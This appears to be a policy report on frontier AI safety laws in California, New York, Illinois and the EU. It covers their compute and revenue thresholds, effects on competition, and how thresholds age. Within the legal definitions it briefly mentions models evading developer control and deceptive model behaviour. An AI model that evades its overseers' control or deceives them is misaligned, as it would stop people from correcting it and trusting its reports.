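# Frontier AI safety rules with safeguards for competition

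## What frontier safety rules require and how they affect competition

Frontier AI safety rules are laws that require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to identify, reduce and disclose the risk that those models will cause a catastrophe. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules since 2024, and the United States Congress is considering a federal version. The rules apply to a market with very few sellers. Leading models are expensive to train but comparatively cheap to run, so the top of the market tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm or a handful can supply everyone more cheaply than many firms could. Vipra and Korinek (2023) present this analysis in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* and conclude that such a market needs regulation because competition constrains its firms only weakly, but that regulation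 can weaken competition further.

### Frontier models, training compute and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators mostly use the amount of computing used in training as a proxy. Training sets a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* likens it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Because it is a total, a developer cannot get under a legal threshold by training more slowly. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, counts the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning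 and other material modifications.

The same text defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Providing information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The American definition also excludes biased hiring software and ordinary fraud, however much damage they do in total. European law is broader and covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

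### The duties

The most common requirement is to publish a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and reports that all nine include a published framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks found. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer (one with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates) must publish a framework that covers tests for dangerous capabilities, responses to the results, protection of model weights against theft, and the handling of models that only its own staff use. The company chooses the methods, but it must follow the ones it writes down. It has thirty days to publish and justify any change, according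 to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this arrangement as a way of producing evidence. It argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The weakness is that a company can limit its obligations by promising little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

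Incident reporting rules require developers to tell a public authority when something has gone badly wrong. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life, and New York allows 72 hours. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's list covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm that has occurred, and deceptive model behaviour that materially raises catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins observe that this high bar limits the burden on companies but may leave governments without enough information to prevent the next incident.

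In an independent audit, a body the developer does not control checks whether the developer meets its safety duties. Legislators have struggled to pass audit requirements. California legislators added an outside-evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York legislators dropped a similar clause. The EU's code of practice, which developers may follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for outside evaluators, but it exempts a developer if its model resembles one already judged safe enough or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

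Release approval would go furthest, since it would let a government keep a model off the market. No American statute provides for it, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation that would. The federal government has already restricted models without such a statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

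### A short chronology

- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047. The bill would have required outside audits, a means of shutting a model down, and identity checks on customers by cloud-computing providers.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a lighter law built on disclosure, which takes effect in January 2026. OpenAI, Meta and Google had lobbied against it, and Anthropic was the only major developer to back it openly, as Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, recounts.
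- December 19, 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act. She signs an amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brings the act close to California's and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.
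- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois SB 315, the first American law to require an independent audit of a developer's safety practices, as Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, points out. The annual audits begin in 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new requirements.
- August 2026: the European Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models.

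The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill in the House, dates from July 23, 2026. Its first version would have barred states from adding their own substantive duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting stronger state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this change as a setback for the technology industry. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes by the end of that month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress.

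### Four routes from safety rule to incumbent advantage

A safety rule can favour incumbents (firms already among the leading frontier developers) over challengers (firms trying to compete with them). It can do so through fixed compliance costs, delay, incumbents' influence over its content, and legal cover for collusion.

A compliance cost is fixed if it stays about the same however much the firm sells. Writing a framework, keeping staff ready to report incidents and paying an auditor are largely costs of this kind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a duty costs every developer $2 million a year. The burden as a share of revenue is then:

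- for a firm with $500 million in revenue, 2 ÷ 500 = 0.4%
- for a firm with $20 million in revenue, 2 ÷ 20 = 10%

The same duty is 25 times as burdensome for the smaller firm. Vipra and Korinek expect this effect in AI. They mention a possible precedent in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which some analysts think the largest technology companies could afford to comply with more easily than their smaller rivals, though this is only suggestive evidence.

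Measuring compliance costs against revenue also overstates the burden on a young company whose investors cover most of its expenses. SB 1047 would have covered new models only if the computing power used to train them cost at least $100 million, and a $2 million compliance cost is 2% of a single training run of that size. Frontier developers would therefore spend far more on computing power than on compliance. The fixed-cost objection is strongest for firms well behind the frontier, which are the easiest for legislators to exempt.

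Delay may well cost a challenger more than paperwork does. An incumbent waiting for permission to release a new model can keep selling its old one, while a challenger with no other product must still pay salaries and rent chips. If the challenger spends $10 million a month, a three-month wait costs it $30 million, fifteen times the yearly compliance bill in the example above. It may also lack the connections to shorten the wait. Anthropic and OpenAI resolved the June 2026 restrictions by negotiating with the administration, and an unknown start-up seems unlikely to get the same hearing. This remains an inference, since no American challenger has yet had to go through a statutory approval process.

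Influence over the rules' content is the best documented of the four, at least when it comes to attempts. Vipra and Korinek describe how Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to put duties on businesses that build on general-purpose models instead of on the models' developers. CSIS finds that Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have supplied much of the industry input to all the frameworks it compared. SB 53 also leaves room for influence because it requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and in such a concentrated industry that consensus is largely the incumbents'. But large companies do not always push for heavier rules. The three that fought SB 53 wanted less regulation, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep out newcomers. Large firms seek rules that suit them, and those rules may be too demanding for a challenger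 or too weak to improve safety.

Some safety measures require rivals to agree with one another, which creates a risk of collusion. An agreement between two laboratories to hold back a dangerous model until they have tested it may benefit the public, but an agreement to hold back a merely better model harms customers, and the two can look alike from outside. Vipra and Korinek suggest that companies could collude on release dates, prices and evaluations, for example by agreeing to assess one another's models leniently. In 2023 they knew of no actual case. They also wanted competition authorities to say clearly which safety agreements are lawful, so that companies would not race to release unsafe systems. Suspicion of collusion has grown since September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and governments to "pace the frontier". The American Conservative's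 *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* replied that the resulting regime would protect Anthropic and other established firms from newcomers.

### The case that safety rules can help challengers

All four routes depend on how a legislature drafts its rule, and a rule that covers only the largest firms can reverse the first. If the hypothetical $2 million duty applies only above $500 million in revenue, the $20 million firm pays nothing and firms above the threshold pay 0.4% of revenue or less. SB 53 follows this pattern. Its findings state an aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a smaller developer that trains a frontier model need only publish basic facts when it releases one, such as the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for going further and regulating large developers as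 entities, much as American law already does with insurers and financial firms.

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He may be right about technology law in general, but the conflict he cited was between age-verification and privacy requirements in online safety laws. His argument applies poorly to frontier laws that reserve their costly duties for companies above $500 million.

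Competition without safety rules also carries risks. A laboratory that spends an extra month testing may lose customers to one that does not, and Vipra and Korinek accept that competitive pressure can lead developers to release products sooner and invest less in safety research. They even allow that a concentrated market might handle this risk better, because a dominant firm has less reason to hurry. A common legal minimum removes part of the disadvantage of being careful without giving one firm control of the market. ARI's account offers some support for this argument. It says that over two years each of the three leading developers weakened or worked around its own safety commitments. ARI campaigns for regulation, and its account does not isolate competition as the cause, but it does show that voluntary commitments do little to bind competing companies.

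Little evidence exists yet on how the new laws affect market entry. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the Illinois audits have not started, so both sides argue mainly from economic theory and other industries.

### Safety advocates and antimonopolists

Safety advocates believe that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that developers will not prevent it unless the law makes them. They fear that the rules will be too weak. ARI insists that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them", and it wants government to set the standards and keep the final power to enforce them.

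Antimonopolists want policy to prevent concentrated private economic power as well as high prices, so they fear rules that protect powerful companies. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, told the technology site Tom's Hardware for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he thinks many of the laboratories' safety views are "very genuinely held". He also thinks the laboratories are commercially vulnerable to cheaper open-weight models, whose published weights let customers run and modify them on their own machines. A safety rule that made such models impractical to release would remove that threat, even if that was not the rule's purpose.

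Many people hold both views. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but call them "wholly incomplete". They want one expert agency to handle both safety testing and market competition. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power, sponsored SB 53 alongside the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

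A frontier safety rule must keep the safety duty effective, so that a developer whose model could cause a catastrophe cannot escape the duty or meet it only on paper. It must also keep entry open, so that a challenger able to build a comparably safe model can bring it to market on the same terms as an incumbent. A legislature could easily meet either requirement alone. Exempting every developer would keep the market open without protecting anyone, and licensing only three trusted companies might reduce the danger while ending competition.

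## Which developers the thresholds cover and exempt

A legislature decides which developers have a safety duty by setting a threshold above which the duty applies. Thresholds in frontier AI laws apply to the model, the company behind it, or both. Training compute and training cost are proxies for how dangerous a model could be, while revenue is a proxy for how much regulation its developer can afford. The laws differ mostly in how they treat developers that score high on one kind of measure and low on the other.

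### The price of 10^26 operations

American legislators have settled on 10^26 FLOP as the mark of a frontier model. What that costs depends on the chips, how well the developer uses them and the price of renting them. Suppose that a chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, that the developer achieves 40% of this in practice, and that the chip rents for $2 an hour. Then:

- effective speed: 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 operations per second
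- chip time: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours
- cost: 69 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

With 30,000 chips, the run would take a little over three months. The estimated cost falls to about $83 million at 50% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and rises to about $280 million at 30% and $3 an hour. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments. A run at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost a tenth of the original estimate, or about $14 million.

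A company that can pay for a training run above 10^26 operations is not small in the ordinary sense, even if its sales are low. Few such companies exist. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, puts the number of models above that level at "only a handful".

### Tests of training cost

California's vetoed SB 1047 covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. On the assumptions above, the cost test exempts no additional models, because every run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million. It starts to matter when computing gets cheaper. At $83 million per 10^26 operations, a developer could exceed the compute threshold by about 20% before reaching the cost threshold.

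SB 1047 had a separate test for companies that fine-tuned (further trained) a model the bill already covered. A company became responsible for the resulting model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, similarly applied to models above both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The developer also had to have spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that this spending test could cover a different group of companies from California's revenue test. A model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more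 than $5 million. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

Both bills joined their tests with "and", so they exempted any developer that stayed below one of them. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, which would shield developers from some liability if they publish safety protocols, uses "or". It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a compute cost above $100 million. At $140 million per 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the "or" lowers the effective compute threshold by more than a quarter.

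### Tests of revenue

SB 53 dropped training cost as a criterion and created two tiers. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a large one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the enacted law, defines an affiliate as any person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a common owner with it. A frontier developer with no sales therefore counts as large if it belongs to a company with $10 billion in revenue, but not if that company holds only a minority stake without control.

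Developers in the lower tier must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They do not have to write a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments or send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

New York's amended act copies both of California's tests. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the state's administrative costs. It exempts accredited universities in New York for their academic research, along with Empire AI, the state's computing consortium.

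Illinois SB 315 uses the same two tests. Legislators from both parties backed it, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the framework and the independent audit only of large frontier developers, both from January 1, 2028. A developer that becomes large after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

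Large developers in New York and Illinois must pay pro rata shares of the cost of administering each state's law. It is unclear from the clauses that create the charge whether the shares depend on revenue. If the states divide the cost equally, a firm with $501 million in revenue will pay as much as one with $100 billion. That would be a small example of the fixed costs that revenue thresholds are meant to avoid.

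The lower tier's duties are also weakly enforced. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to large frontier developers. California's penalty of up to $1 million also applies only to them, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 53. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law in all three states but does not risk these fines.

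The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so it also gives fast-growing companies a delay. A start-up whose revenue jumps from $50 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier until January 2028. This helps challengers, but the fuller duties can take effect a year after the release of the model that brought in most of the revenue.

### How California's line rose from $100 million to $500 million

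California's legislators changed SB 53's threshold more than once, and the letters in an early floor analysis by the California Legislature address different versions of the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called a test of $100 million in compute costs arbitrary. It argued that the test would catch developers of harmless systems, miss smaller dangerous ones and lose its meaning as prices changed. It wanted a threshold based on capabilities and uses. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, defended a test of 10^26 operations with no mention of revenue. It reasoned that companies training at that scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so the bill would not burden small developers.

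A later draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The amendments of September 5, 2025, raised it to $500 million, just over three weeks before the governor signed the bill. The same amendments created the lighter tier, removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly privacy committee said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", but it did not name anyone who had asked for the $500 million figure.

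After the change, opponents still objected to any test of company size. In a joint letter to the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups CCIA and TechNet argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company they described as a small entity with a hugely influential model. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the updated floor analysis, reprints the letter. Governor Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones.

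The trade groups also quoted the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert panel that Newsom convened after the veto. The panel had called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because they could miss small developers of powerful models and could cover huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The second concern does not apply to the enacted law, which covers a large retailer or bank only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The first concern is stronger, but the letter overstated the gap. It said that SB 53 covered such models only when their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, although developers below that threshold still have the basic duties.

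Anthropic took the opposite side, praising the bill for focusing on large companies and exempting smaller ones that were "less likely to develop powerful models". That reasonably describes most small companies, but not the ones the revenue threshold affects, all of which have already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The choice between these positions affects competition. A test based only on the model would put the costly duties on challengers as well as incumbents, so the trade groups' proposal would have suited their largest members even if they made it for safety reasons. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million exempted companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million that could also afford a training run of about $140 million, and there can have been very few of those in 2025.

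Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a different combination of thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $100 million or annual spending of about $1 billion on research and development or capital equipment. The spending test, which SB 53 lacks, would cover a well-funded developer that spends heavily but has no revenue.

### The European presumption and its exceptions

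The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "systemic risk", a broader category than catastrophic risk in American law. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

Article 52 of the act sets out how a developer can contest the presumption:

1. The developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
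2. It may submit evidence that its model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts the argument or rejects it. If it rejects it, the full duties apply.
4. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a new assessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. According to the California working group's account in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the criteria include the size of the model and its training data, its capability test results, its energy use and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that the compute threshold misses.

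No American frontier law has a comparable procedure. A developer that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations cannot avoid the rules by arguing that the model is harmless, and a state cannot apply its law to a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25. The European procedure fits the risk more closely, but it favours developers with the lawyers and test results to build a case. A challenger deciding whether to train a model also cannot know whether the Commission will accept its argument, whereas the American thresholds are far more predictable.

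The EU's code of practice gives small firms some relief, mainly from reporting. The act says that reporting commitments in such codes should reflect differences in size and capacity, and under the code's safety chapter, small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps" may be exempt from some of them. These firms can also ask the Commission's AI Office for support with model evaluations. A small developer of a systemic-risk model must still assess its risks and keep them acceptable.

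Under the EU's general definition, a small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Small mid-caps are somewhat larger. These limits are far below California's $500 million threshold, so a company can be too big for relief in Europe and still fall in the lower tier in California.

### The triggers compared

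Under the three state laws, the basic duties apply to any developer that meets the compute test, and the fuller duties apply only to those that also meet the revenue test.

| Rule | Quantity measured | Level | "And" or "or" | Who is exempt | From which duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training compute; training cost | 10^26 FLOP; $100 million | And | Developers below either level | All |
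| RAISE Act as first passed | Training compute; cost of the model; total spending on frontier training | 10^26 FLOP; $100 million; $100 million | And, with a lower cost line for distilled models | Developers below any level; universities doing academic research | All |
| SB 53 | Training compute; revenue with affiliates | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million | And, for the fuller duties | Frontier developers with $500 million or less | Framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use |
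| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | And, for the fuller duties | Frontier developers with $500 million or less | As SB 53, plus disclosure statement and fees |
| | | | | New York universities doing academic research; Empire AI | All |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | And, for the fuller duties | Frontier developers with $500 million or less | As SB 53, plus audit, disclosure statement and fees |
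| EU AI Act | Training compute; other criteria set by law | 10^25 FLOP; Commission's judgment | Or | Developers that rebut the presumption | Systemic-risk duties |
| | | | | Small firms that follow the code | Some reporting |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Revenue; research or capital spending | About $100 million; about $1 billion a year | Or | Developers below both levels | All |

### Five developers under the same rules

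The differences are easier to see with concrete cases. All five developers below are invented, and the training costs use the $140 million estimate.

- **Incumbent:** a laboratory with $20 billion in revenue trains a closed model with 5 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $700 million.
- **Funded laboratory:** a company with 150 staff, $3 billion from investors and no revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, for about $280 million.
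- **Fine-tuner:** a bank with $50 billion in revenue takes another company's model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and adds 10^24 of its own, for about $1.4 million.
- **University:** a private university in California with $4 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on donated chips and publishes the weights. The computing would have cost about $170 million.
- **Foreign developer:** a company in Asia, whose affiliates bring its revenue to $2 billion, releases an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for about $70 million.

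"Full" in the next table means all of a law's main safety duties, and "basic" means the lower tier.

| Developer | SB 1047 | RAISE, first version | SB 53 | RAISE, amended | SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Funded laboratory | Full | Full | Basic | Basic | Basic | Full, with some relief on reporting |
| Fine-tuner | None | None | None | None | Probably none | None |
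| University | Full | None | Full | Full | Full | Unclear |
| Foreign developer | None | None | None | None | None | Full |

Every rule covers the incumbent, but the rules differ most on the funded laboratory. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act based coverage on a developer's spending, so they would have treated the laboratory like the incumbent. The three enacted state laws use revenue instead, so the laboratory can release a model as powerful as the incumbent's without publishing a framework or any risk assessment. Europe imposes the full duties on the laboratory but probably counts it as a small enterprise despite its $3 billion, because it has few staff and no turnover, unless its investors' holdings are large enough to change the calculation.

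The case for the American exemption is that this laboratory is the kind of challenger competition policy is meant to protect, but a company that can spend $280 million on one training run gains little from the exemption. The exemption also deprives the public of the main source of information about a model as capable as the incumbent's. A spending test like Anthropic's would cover the laboratory if it spent $1 billion or more a year, and would still exempt companies that cannot afford to train at the frontier.

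The bank falls outside nearly every rule despite its size, which is reasonable because its contribution to the model's capabilities is tiny. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the bank's own 10^24 operations count. Illinois omits those words and covers anyone who trains a frontier model with enough computing power, and the count includes the original training run. A strict reader could conclude that the bank has trained a model of more than 3 × 10^26 operations and must have an annual audit. A court would more likely hold that the original developer did the training, but a company that wants to build on an open-weight model has to allow for the risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if it uses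 more than a third of the original training compute, and the bank used about 0.3%.

The university shows that revenue is a poor measure of resources for AI. Its $4 billion comes from tuition, research grants and perhaps a hospital, yet SB 53 as worded makes it a large frontier developer with the same duties as the incumbent. New York's amended act would not exempt it, but would exempt a university in Manhattan running the same project, because the exemption covers only universities "in New York State". A public university in Illinois might also fall outside that state's law, since the definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The EU's AI Act excludes models developed solely for scientific research, but publishing the weights for anyone to use may go beyond that purpose.

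The foreign developer is exempt from all the American laws because of its model's compute, not because of its size or location. If it trained its next model with four times as much compute, it would owe the full duties in all three states. Crowell & Moring explain that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users there, and publishing weights counts as deployment. It is unclear whether an attorney general could collect a $1 million penalty from a company with no American staff or assets. Weak enforcement abroad would put an American challenger of the same size at a disadvantage, because the states could enforce the laws against it. The EU's AI Act already covers the foreign developer, and publishing weights does not exempt it because the Act's open-source exemption excludes models with systemic risk. The Act also requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint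 a representative there, whom the Commission can pursue.

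## How thresholds become outdated or are avoided

A model's danger depends on its capabilities, but thresholds rely on proxies such as compute, which track capabilities less well over time. Developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, so dangerous models can fall below a fixed threshold. They also train increasingly large models, so more models exceed it.

### Falling compute requirements

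If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^26 ÷ r^t FLOP after t years. The table applies this formula to four rates within the range of current estimates. The costs start from about $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, as before, with chip prices held constant.

| Yearly fall | Compute after one year | Compute after two years | Cost after two years | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
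|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $16 million | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | $1.4 million | 12 months |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | $350,000 | 9 months |

The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one, but at these rates that buys only nine months to two years.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). From three generations of Meta's Llama models, they estimated that capability rises by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute when the training recipe stays the same. Frontier capability rose by 0.297 points a year beyond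 what extra compute explained. Achieving that yearly gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9 times as much compute. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of models. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from a research institute that tracks computing trends, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a safety research group, finds 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the trends. It forecasts about twentyfold for the coming year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

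These rates may not hold for a small developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and training data, which help mainly in large training runs. If that is right, a small developer working far below 10^26 operations gains less from new techniques than an incumbent does, and the threshold goes out of date more slowly. But the evidence is thin because, as Epoch AI points out, the experiments used very small models and the paper extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. The benchmarks behind all these estimates also mostly test skills such as mathematics and reasoning, so nobody knows how fast the compute needed to train a model that can help with a biological weapon is falling.

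Compute and capability have already diverged among frontier models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. Grok 4, which xAI had released about a month earlier, performed similarly but used around five times the compute, or roughly 3.3 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 is therefore above the threshold and GPT-5 is below it, even though Ho and colleagues rank GPT-5 as more capable. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer under SB 53 if it had trained any other model above the threshold, but the duties that come with each new frontier model would not apply to GPT-5.

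Whether this matters for safety depends on how dangerous the models at the threshold were. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must lower a threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it, and that compute rules would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such models. But if the models of 2025 were not dangerous, reproducing them cheaply in 2027 does little harm. Supporters of SB 1047 meant 10^26 as a rough marker for the next generation of models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), no research links that number to catastrophic risk.

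### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They projected the total computing power available for AI, growing about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the two years after that, then divided this among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Running the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions gave these medians and 90% intervals for the cumulative number of models:

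| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar figure by another method. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance and training time, then estimates how many other models will come near that size. It forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030 the median is 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. Epoch counts a model only if it involved a new training run, so a law that treated every substantially modified version as a new model would cover more.

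Neither forecast has had a demanding test. Kumar and Manning found that every observed count from 2020 to 2023 fell inside their intervals, but they had fitted their model to data from the same period. Both forecasts also assume that training runs will keep growing quickly, and Epoch AI has since noted that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. The law firm Crowell & Moring refers to "only a handful" of models above 10^26, which is imprecise but also suggests that the real number is below the forecasts. If so, regulators have fewer models to supervise than expected and are more likely to miss capable ones.

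If more models than expected cross the compute threshold, this would be a bigger problem for challengers in Europe than in the United States, where revenue tests shield them. As training gets cheaper, ever smaller companies can afford a 10^25 FLOP run, which triggers the EU's full duties.

### Ways around a compute threshold

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews research on four ways to build a frontier-level model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use more compute when running the model. All four are established engineering methods, but there is no evidence that anyone has chosen them to escape a law.

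The biggest change in the industry has been the use of more compute during inference, when a model is answering requests. A model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can outperform a larger model that answers at once. OpenAI's o1 made the method prominent in September 2024, and the other leading developers soon copied it. According to a study cited by Epoch AI, early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Ansari raises the possibility that heavy inference could let a model trained with 10^24 operations do what would otherwise take 10^26. Neither the EU's compute threshold nor the American ones count inference compute.

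*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes including inference in any measure of a model's performance. This would be awkward for a legal threshold. If the law counted all inference, a harmless model could exceed the threshold by becoming popular. If it counted the inference used for each answer, the result would depend on settings that a customer can change after release, and the developer of an open-weight model would not know about the change.

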